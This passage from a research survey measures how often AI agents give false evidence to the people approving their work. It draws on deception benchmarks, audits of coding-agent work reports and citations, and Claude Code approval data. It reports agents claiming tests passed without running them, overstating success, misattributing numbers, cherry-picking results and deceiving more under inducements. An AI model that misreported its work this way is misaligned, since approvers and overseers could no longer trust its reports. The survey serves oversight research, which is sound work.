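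GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own. The grading was fairly simple because the researchers had created the faults, so GPT-5 mostly had to decide whether an answer mentioned them.

### Adding pressure or temptation

Guo and colleagues' prompts did not encourage dishonesty. To measure what encouragement adds, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions that differ in one passage. The neutral version gives routine instructions. The other introduces pressure, a reward, an opportunity to avoid scrutiny, or a conflict between goals. Their figures for nine models give these averages:

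| Type of task | Deceptive runs, neutral version | Deceptive runs, version with inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting evidence | 10% | 51% |
| Writing and testing code | 10% | 37% |
| Long workflows with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

An AI judge, Claude Fable 5, classified the runs. On a sample of 100, its verdicts agreed with the combined verdicts of five human readers 97% of the time. OverclaimBench has weaker support for its judge, which was compared with itself rather than with people.

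Some of the inducements are obvious. In one task, the agent must download an inspection record for an aircraft maintenance job and file a status report. The download fails with an error, and no other copy exists. In both versions of the task, the report's recipient cannot see the agent's files or logs. The version with the inducement adds: "Users can't review the files; just return the download location." This reminds the agent that nobody can check, but it is also an instruction to return a location. An agent that invents a location has given false evidence, but some of the increase may come from following a bad instruction rather than from exploiting weak oversight.

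Adding inducements to deceive can reduce deception. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 tool-use tasks that offered a reward, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with all four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model recognised the stronger manipulation. A single remark about a bonus in an otherwise ordinary request may therefore cause more deception than an obvious invitation to lie, although the experiment covered only one model and one order of inducements.

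### From a benchmark rate to an approver's odds

A benchmark gives different models the same tasks, so it can show which models misreport more often on those tasks, but the ranking may not hold elsewhere. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest misreporting rate of the nine models on the neutral tool-use tasks of Xu and colleagues, at 2.2%, but it gave misleading reports in 56 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench. Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.6-sol on the tool-use tasks, at 9.3%, but a lower one on OverclaimBench, at 36 of 100 runs.

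The difference may lie in how the failures arise. In the aircraft task, a tool returns an error and the report has a field for the tool's status. In OverclaimBench, the agent stops reading and no error message marks the gap. Training against the first kind of failure may do little to prevent the second. OpenAI has trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but Smyth and colleagues found that its later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

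Benchmark rates are also a poor guide to how often approvers will meet bad evidence in ordinary use, because researchers choose or create the conditions in which it appears. Suppose agents hide 60% of tool failures, and a hidden failure always leaves the evidence bad. The $3 check from the earlier example is worth making when q is above 0.75%. If tools fail in 2% of real requests, q from this cause is 1.2%, so the check is worth making. If they fail in 0.5% of requests, q is 0.3% and it is not. A benchmark can measure the 60%, but estimating the failure rate requires records of real work. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and if they are more honest then, the measured rates are too low.

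None of the four studies shows whether agents intend to mislead. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent and offer two explanations for it, either of which would produce the same false reports on a benchmark. Graders in training may be unable to tell whether an agent did the work, and so reward reports that look complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing work from saying they had done it.

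The cause of these misstatements could matter to approvers in the long run. Careless reporting should be about equally common whether or not anyone is likely to check, whereas an agent that has learned to seek approval might put its false claims where approvers rarely look. Researchers could test this by changing only what they tell the agent about which claims the approver will verify. Xu and colleagues' opportunity tasks come close, but a cleaner test would omit the instruction to return a download location.

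## Logs of real work: how often agents' reports are wrong in use

Unlike benchmarks, logs of ordinary work record tasks that nobody designed to produce false reports. Most logs available to outside researchers come from programming, and studies of them focus on work reports, which are agents' accounts of what they did and found. Agents usually write these reports after acting, but a report becomes a justification when a developer reads it to decide whether to merge the code, deploy it or let the agent continue. The studies mainly measure how good this evidence is, and none tests whether an approver would notice a dangerous action.

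### Reports checked against the records

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). The reports came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) assembled from developers who had agreed to log their work. The researchers chose 500 sessions at random, took one report from each session that had one, and excluded reports that were outside the study's scope or that they could not classify. One researcher compared the claims in each remaining report with the conversation and tool records before it, and a second verified the results.

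A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. In one contradicted claim, an agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but its code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. A claim that goes beyond the records may still be true. The 162 reports include both kinds, so the share with a claim shown to be false is probably lower than 37%.

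The researchers accepted some claims that the agent had not checked. For example, one agent reported that an installation command had generated a file, but it never looked for the file. They accepted this claim because the file had been absent before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file. They left a claim unresolved when the relevant evidence was missing from the logs. Some of these unresolved claims may be false, as may some that the researchers never extracted from the reports, and counting them would raise the rate.

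Unfaithful claims tend to occur together. Of the 162 reports that contained any, 100 contained at least two, so an approver who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report. About one in five claims with a definite verdict were unfaithful (484 of 2,356), a count inferred from the accuracy scores that Yang and colleagues published for FaithDetector, their automated checker.

If q, the chance of bad evidence, is 0.37 for a whole report, a three-minute check that costs $3 and catches 80% of bad reports is worth its cost when the average loss from a bad report is more than about $10. But reports in the sample had about six such claims each, and nobody could check six claims properly in three minutes. Many of the errors would also make no difference to an approver's decision, which lowers the average loss.

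### What the unfaithful claims were about

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 unfaithful claims into four categories, with a few claims in more than one. The claims came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and told the user it should start normally. It hung on the next try. |
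| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent added four to-do items to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent explained a missing message by saying that the tool never prints it in trial runs. The user had a trial run that printed it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version. |

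The plugin test did run and pass, but the agent left out that it had not involved the real program, so this is a case of selective evidence. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong code repository, so the changes never reached the pull request (the proposal to merge them). An approver who opened the test results would have found 225 genuine passes, and would have needed to check the pull request itself to find the fault.

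Fabricated evidence seems much rarer in this set. The closest subtype, false statements about whether or when an action happened or what it changed, has only 13 claims (3.8%). This may be partly because the set includes only errors that users caught and agents admitted. A user whose plugin hangs has an obvious reason to challenge the agent's report, but one whose plugin works may never ask whether the agent really ran the test it cited.

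Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The minutes include the agent's responses and tool use but not the user's reading and thinking between messages. They are also a poor estimate of the time an early check would save, because much of the time went on finishing work that the agent had left undone. These figures do not cover unfaithful claims that nobody challenged.

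### Objections from developers

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions but counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify again that a task was completely finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error caused by a missing database column.

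An AI model searched the sessions for such episodes, and a second pass removed those that the quoted conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes of misalignment, the researchers' term for any visible breakdown between developer and agent. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately, while others involved faults such as ignored instructions or broken code.

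That percentage is a share of problems, so it does not measure how often agents misreport their work. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 per 100 sessions. If any session had more than one such episode, fewer than 18% of sessions were affected.

Agents give inaccurate reports of their work about equally often in code editors and command-line tools, at about 17 and 18 per 100 sessions respectively. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for a larger share of episodes in command-line tools (27%, compared with 20% in editors) because editor sessions have more episodes overall.

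Between February 2025 and April 2026, self-reporting problems grew as a share of episodes, while the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell. False reports could have become less common even as their share grew, if other problems declined faster. The growth in share is not statistically significant when editors and command-line tools are analyzed separately.

Tang and colleagues probably missed many false reports. They discarded about 4,900 candidate episodes in which an agent seemed not to have done what it reported, because the action could have happened outside the recorded conversation. Without a full record of the agent's actions, neither a researcher nor an approver can tell whether the agent made up an action or took it outside the conversation.

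A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that many unfaithful reports pass without an objection, although the samples differ. Yang and colleagues read at most one report from each of 500 sessions and found an unfaithful claim in 162 of them (32%). In the data of Tang and colleagues, at most 18% of sessions contain a recorded objection to a false report. Some developers may have missed the problem, while others may have fixed it silently or not cared. These cases look the same in the logs, so the logs don't show how many developers checked.

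### Complaints on Reddit

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. An AI classifier found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling delegated work in ways their users had not expected. In 10.3% of these, the agent misreported its own actions ("execution misrepresentation"). In another 0.8%, it misrepresented a source or other information it cited ("reference misrepresentation").

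People rarely post about accurate reports, so neither percentage measures how often agents make false statements. The percentages also don't establish that agents misreport actions thirteen times as often as they misrepresent sources, because many of the posts come from programming communities, where agents probably cite fewer publications than in research or legal work.

Mittal and colleagues tested whether the number of complaints about a failure reflects how many users have experienced it. They showed 73 frequent users of agents written scenarios of failures and asked whether the same thing had happened to them. Across the 23 types of failure, the number of complaints on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of users who had experienced the failure (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

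The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious types to be harder to notice, and they rated execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to notice. These are opinions about short scenarios, and the study did not test whether anyone could spot a false report. If these opinions are right, complaints will underrepresent some of the most serious failures.

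### How much of the work a summary covers

An accurate report can still leave out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their traces in 5,115 sessions from *SWE-chat*. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

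It is reasonable for a report to be short, since one that covered every action would be as long as the log. But a short report gives an approver little information about what the agent did. An AI model that tried to reconstruct which types of action the agents had taken from the reports alone scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A sparse report is also only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

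Some approvers approve a plan before the work starts and read a report when it is done. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the trace of its actions. The measure is coarse because it sorts all steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and most reports contain only a few steps to compare. Still, a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

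Some of the hand-checked claims had no basis in the trace. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request, but its trace contained no command that would have created one. Both reports are fabricated evidence, like the restore test for archive-07 that nobody ran.

In the same study, automated matching found no support in the trace for 35.3% of claims. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 37% found by Yang and colleagues, which is a share of reports, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich decline to draw any conclusion from it. An AI judge made about half of the matching decisions, and it agreed with a human reader on only 56% of a sample of 99 claims. In most disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the human did not, so the true figure by the study's standard is probably higher than 35.3%.

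The two studies' results differ greatly, since Yang and colleagues judged only about one claim in five unfaithful in sessions from the same collection. The studies also applied different standards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for an action in the trace that supported each claim, while Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. An approver who wants positive evidence for every claim should therefore expect to reject more than one in five.

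### Figures from the AI companies

AI companies can examine far more agent traffic than outside researchers can, and they publish some results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, the GPT-5.6 models went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own employees.

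That figure covers any behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Because it includes dangerous actions as well as false evidence, false reports alone must account for less than 0.25% by this measure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. These flags also cover many kinds of behaviour. A separate system monitors the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use, and AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that deception and concealed uncertainty each made up under 1% of that traffic.

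The closest figures for Anthropic's models come from a test, not real use. Digital Applied's (2026) review of the company's June 2026 system card gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Why the rates differ

| Source | Counted out of | What has to happen for a case to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | Researchers find at least one claim that the records contradict or do not establish | 37.24% |
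| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | A developer objects to an inaccurate report | About 18 episodes per 100 sessions |
| Mittal and colleagues | 6,623 failures described on Reddit | A user posts about the failure | 10.3% misreported actions, 0.8% misrepresented references |
| Transformer, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding tasks from OpenAI staff | The agent does something a user would not expect and would strongly object to | About 0.25%, including dangerous actions |

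The highest rate in the table is about 150 times the lowest, probably in large part because the studies differ in how serious a problem must be to count. One agent in *SWE-chat* updated a form, missed two other places on the same page that needed the change, and reported that all changes were in place. Yang and colleagues count that as unfaithful, but few users would object to it as strongly as to an agent uploading their private data. Someone deciding whether to approve the deletion of a storage volume needs a standard closer to that of Yang and colleagues, because even a small overstatement about which servers use the volume could lead them to approve a deletion they should have refused.

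The models also differ in age. Tang and colleagues used sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Their *SWE-chat* sessions date from the last four months of that period. If agents' reports on real work have improved as much as the summaries in Anthropic's test, the 37% is far too high for current models. But the improvement may not extend to every task. Smyth and colleagues found that newer models still gave misleading reports on most of the long reviews they left incomplete.

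The outside studies are not independent of one another. Yang and colleagues rely on *SWE-chat*, as do Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and it also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues used. Any peculiarity of that collection therefore affects all three studies. The developers whose sessions it contains chose to make their logs public, most of them used Claude Code, and sessions may be missing where they abandoned the work.

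The focus on programming affects the rates in two ways. A programmer can often test a claim of success by running the program, and an error message leads to an objection that researchers can count. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a market or a legal dispute gets no error message if the summary is wrong, so counts based on objections would probably miss more errors in those fields. Agents doing that work also rely more on published sources and less on tests, so they may make different kinds of error. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered a collection of logs from outside programming, but it recorded only the agents' actions and screen coordinates, not the text they wrote.

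## Audits of cited sources: invented, misattributed, one-sided and out-of-date evidence

Deep research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. Anyone can check this evidence by opening the cited pages, without seeing the agent's log. Several groups have audited the quality of the evidence in such reports since 2025. Nobody in these audits approves an action, so they can't show whether an approver would open a citation or notice a dangerous action.

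### Addresses that lead nowhere

A web address for a page that never existed is the easiest fabrication to count. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more than 23,000 addresses cited by ten models and agents, most of them released in 2025. A dead link may once have worked, so the researchers counted one as fabricated only if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were fabricated by this measure, and up to 6.6% more were dead links to pages that had once existed.

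Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a deep research agent, had the highest rate of cited web addresses that probably never existed, about 15 of the roughly 113 in an average report. The rate for OpenAI's deep research agent was 3.5%. Most of its dead links had archived copies, which suggests that it found real pages through an outdated search index.

Rao and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, although they would also count a real page as fabricated if the archive had never saved it. An approver can easily catch this kind of fabrication, because clicking the link gives an error.

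### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link says little about whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, put the citations of 14 models through three tests: whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. An AI judge did the second and third. The 11 commercial models did well on the first two tests and much worse on the third, as these four show:

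| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An approver who clicks on a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, often wrongly. The claim may still be true even if the page doesn't support it.

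The method probably makes the third column look somewhat worse than it should. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the agent may not have meant it to cover. The judge also failed any citation it was uncertain about.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. Over 92% of the cited pages were on topic at every setting. More searching went with worse citations in this experiment, though an approver might take a long list of searches as a sign of care.

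Other audits also find many unsupported claims, at rates that vary with the system and the method. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that the cited page supported the statement for 79% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode and 58% from Perplexity's. In the reports that *DeepFact* (2026) used as test material, 27.0% of claims were unsupported.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where such errors begin in three systems in which several agents pass notes to an orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report. In one, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that nothing in its notes supported. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source that the notes had named.

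Agents made the fewest mistakes when summarising a single document, with errors in between 1% and 15% of sentences. When an AI-Q agent summarised all the pages from a search together, 62% of its sentences contained errors. An AI model classified these errors, and its labels matched people's on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that an agent's summary of one ticket is more trustworthy than its combined summary of twenty.

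### A multiplier that was really a stopwatch reading

Agents also often misattribute results when they cite their own experiments. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The benchmark's makers released the agents' working files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number. They sampled 256 numbers and excluded 45 that were not results, such as chosen settings. They traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 had no source.

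One agent's paper on quantum computing reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for CNOT gates, a basic operation on quantum bits. Someone who searched the agent's files for 1.57 would find it in a log, but there it is the time in seconds that one step took to run, which is unrelated to the number of gates.

Other mix-ups are harder to spot and matter more. One paper reported a fidelity score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score came from the baseline method used for comparison. A manager deciding whether to adopt the new method would have been looking at the baseline's result.

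Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately sampled many numbers that were likely to be traceable. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. Their published accuracy scores imply that between a quarter and a third of all the numbers lacked the right source.

The obvious automatic check, searching the files for the same value, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also matched 88% of the decoys the researchers made by slightly changing real numbers, because large result files contain so many values. The researchers' own checker compares the words around a number with the label on the matching result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers in the papers, and most of the rest were traceable too.

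The checker certified 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but only 8% in those by Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra's figure is less certain because only four of its papers went through the checker.

Both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, though they worked without seeing the checker's verdicts and agreed on 94% of the numbers they both labelled. The six numbers without a source may not be inventions, because an agent can calculate a value and never save it. The low share of fabrication was found among agents that had run real experiments and had plenty of real numbers to mix up. It may not hold for agents whose experiments never ran, because they would have fewer real numbers to mix up.

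### What the cited pages also say

Contrary evidence seems to exist fairly often, which gives agents the chance to leave it out. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier work in which searches returned contradictory evidence for 25% of general questions, even when the question was unambiguous.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gave deep research agents 168 questions on contested topics and called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. The share of one-sided answers ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Microsoft's Copilot. The measure is crude, since a single token sentence makes an answer count as balanced. Some questions also presuppose an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and an agent that answers them as asked will be one-sided. Agents at work often receive instructions that similarly favor one conclusion.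 The agent that proposed deleting archive-07 had been told to cut storage costs, an instruction that encourages an agent to look for reasons to delete things.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, use a finer measure. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven systems and had two AI agents search the pages each report cited, one for support and the other for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then compared each conclusion with everything the agents had found and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

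On the largest of four question sets, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol reached that score, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. In one report, an agent had to explain how an AI system can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It recommended protecting the system's important parts without permanently freezing them, although the pages it cited included evidence that freezing works.

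These rates may be too high. When a person scored a sample of the same conclusions, they gave 3 or more to only 62% of those the judge had flagged. The two human scorers gave the same score only 58% of the time, so their scores are not a very firm standard for checking the judge.

Part of the explanation is that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts, typically under 600 characters, which seldom leaves room for a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the pages and instructions to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The text or the instructions alone helped much less. Approvers would therefore benefit from knowing whether the agent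 opened a page, which the citation doesn't show.

### Scoring what is missing

The smoothing audit can find only omissions that the cited pages reveal. If an agent never cites a contrary study, neither of the two searching agents will see it. To score that omission, an auditor has to know what the agent could have cited.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed in advance a pool of candidate studies for each of 200 questions from systematic reviews. They scored the direction of the evidence in each of the 3,169 studies from −1 to 1. Agents could search for only four rounds, so they read only part of each pool. Changing only whether supporting or opposing studies came first in the search results moved the average score of the studies they read by 0.24. An agent could therefore quote every study it read accurately and still reach a different conclusion depending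 on the order of the results.

A pool makes omissions measurable, but only omissions from that pool, and nobody can list everything on the open web. A company's own systems are easier to list. For archive-07, anyone who compared the agent's log search with an inventory of every server with access to the volume would see that Dublin was missing.

Automated detectors struggle with omissions even when they are given the fact to look for. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of summaries in which one version left out a chosen fact. They scored each detector on how often it would rank an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one, so guessing would score 50%. The best existing method they tested scored 64%. Their own method changes the fact in the source and measures how much less likely the summary then becomes according to a language model.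 It scored between 76% and 83%, but only about 60% after they corrected for the effect of rewording alone. A person who knew the fact could probably see that it was missing by reading the summary, but approvers seldom know it beforehand.

Unreported experiments are easier to count than unread sources, because a complete record of the agent's runs includes every result it could have reported. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and, like Milgrom's salesman, submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Once the researchers removed selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

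Agents do not always behave this way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Seven of the 11 people surveyed for the study had expected cherry-picking. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, the AI judge, which had access to the working files, recorded failures on only 5% of its checks for selective reporting.

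A record of runs still leaves out the analyses that an agent could have done but didn't. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) suggests having other agents reanalyse the same data under different reasonable choices, so that readers can compare the reported conclusion with the range of possible ones. That may be worthwhile for a scientific claim, but it would be a lot of work for one approval.

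### Facts that change before the action runs

Programmers call the interval between checking a fact and relying on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it arises when an agent reads an inbox or a calendar in one step and acts in a later step as though nothing has changed. Even a short gap can matter. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a web page can change while an agent operating a browser is choosing an action, so the agent may click on something different from what it saw.

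Human approval can stretch this gap from seconds to days. Here is a possible timeline for archive-07, with one more change added after the approval:

| Time | Event | Age of the agent's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The agent reads the ticket and the access log | 0 hours |
| Wednesday 16:00 | The owner reopens the ticket | 54 hours |
| Thursday 11:00 | The engineer approves the deletion | 73 hours |
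| Friday 14:00 | A colleague starts storing new files on the volume | 100 hours |
| Friday 22:00 | The deletion runs | 108 hours |

No check on Thursday could find the new files, because they don't exist yet. A person or program would have to check again just before the deletion runs.

We lack good measurements of how often evidence goes out of date. *Mind the Gap* sorts test tasks by whether a change could invalidate something the agent has read, but it does not measure how often such changes occur in practice. Rao and colleagues found dead links to real pages, but these are a poor measure of outdated evidence, because a fact can remain true after its page disappears and an outdated page can stay online for a long time.

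A single rate would not help much anyway, because the risk depends on the length of the gap. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the owner reopens a ticket like this one. The risk is about 0.002% over three minutes, but about 4.4% over the 108 hours in the timeline. In the earlier example, a $3 check was worth making once the chance of bad evidence exceeded 0.75%. This risk alone would pass that level after about 18 hours. An approver who answers requests within minutes can reasonably ignore it, but the check is worth making for one who works through a week's backlog.

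Not every change matters, either. The owner of archive-07 might have reopened the ticket only to correct a typing error. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has read that a data snapshot is valid and ready for release. A routine audit update and a failed validation would each give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation would make the release unsafe. Counting every change as stale evidence would therefore overstate the problem.

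### What the citation gives away

| Kind of failure | Closest measured rate | What the citation alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 3% to 13% of cited web addresses (Rao and colleagues) | A dead link, if there is a link |
| Misattributed | 23% to 61% of commercial models' citations do not support the claim (Onweller and colleagues) | Nothing, unless the source's title or label gives it away |
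| Selective | 23% to 93% of main conclusions overstate the cited evidence (Singha Roy and colleagues) | Nothing |
| Stale | No good rate | The age of the evidence, if there is a date |

The rates have different denominators, so they can't show how many times more common one kind is than another. The second row includes claims that no source supports as well as real evidence attached to the wrong claim.

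In one test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues directly compared fabricated and misattributed numbers. They gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, the passage around each number and the three closest matches from the agent's files. The model accepted none of the 6 fabricated numbers, which had no source, but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The comparison is rough because there were so few fabricated numbers, but it suggests that a number from a real result, even the wrong one, is more convincing than a number with no source.

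Fabrication may be harder to spot in approval requests than in research reports. The archive-07 request mentions a restore test but doesn't link to a record of it, so there is no dead link to reveal that the test was invented. If the software required a link to the test record, an agent that had invented the test would have to leave the field empty, supply a link that failed, or link to a different test. An approver could spot the first two in seconds, but to catch the third they would have to notice that the record was for archive-01 rather than archive-07.

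## Usage data and interviews: how approvers behave at work

Agents' evidence is wrong often enough to deserve checking in many cases, but it is harder to find out whether approvers check it. Anthropic publishes figures on how people answer its coding agent's prompts, and researchers have interviewed developers who oversee agents. None of these sources records whether an approver opened the evidence an agent cited. The usage figures count decisions about actions, and the interviews cover evidence checking only through developers' own accounts of their habits.

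### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that a second model would review actions by default on most plans. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported a rate of 93%. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate as high as 97% suggests that many users approve by reflex.

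The rate alone can't establish that. Suppose three approvers each answer 1,000 prompts and refuse 30 of them:

| Approver's habit | Requests that deserve refusal | Of those, allowed | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only bad requests | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses 3 in 100 at random | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| Refuses only commands that would slow the work down, none of them dangerous | 5 | 5 | 100% |

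All three have an approval rate of 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused, and Anthropic's figure doesn't include that.

If approvers refused whenever they found bad evidence, the rate implies that they found it in at most 3% of prompts. But they may have found it more often and approved anyway because the action was harmless.

Response times would be more informative. An engineer who approves the deletion of archive-07 four seconds after the prompt appears hasn't searched the backup system. A slow answer proves less, since the engineer may have been doing something else. A company could learn more by comparing its approval log with the access logs of its ticket and backup systems to count how often approvers opened the cited record before answering. Anthropic's two accounts include neither response times nor counts of this kind.

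It is also unclear why refusals fell from 7% to 3% between March and August. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have made fewer requests worth refusing. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured both rates the same way.

At least some refusals stop dangerous actions. To test its automatic reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had tried to go dangerously beyond what an employee wanted. The employee had refused some of these actions, while others were discovered only afterwards. The company doesn't say how many were in each group.

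### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely. They probably do, because plans appear less often than commands and include more explanation.

But users would probably refuse plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully. A plan involves choices of taste and priority, so a developer may reject a safe one because they want a different design. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has done little yet. Once the developer has approved a plan, most of the commands that follow should fit it, so there are fewer reasons to refuse them.

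A rejected plan is weak evidence that approvers check citations. Developers know what they want built, so they can often judge a plan without looking anything up. An engineer might reject a plan to delete old storage volumes because the team is busy this week, without checking whether they are unused.

### Permission given in advance

The 97% covers only the prompts that people see, and many users have arranged to see fewer of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.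 A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts switched off.

Users write a standing rule before the agent has gathered evidence for the actions the rule covers. If the engineer had already allowed all `delete-volume` commands, the agent could have deleted archive-07 without anyone reading or checking its three citations.

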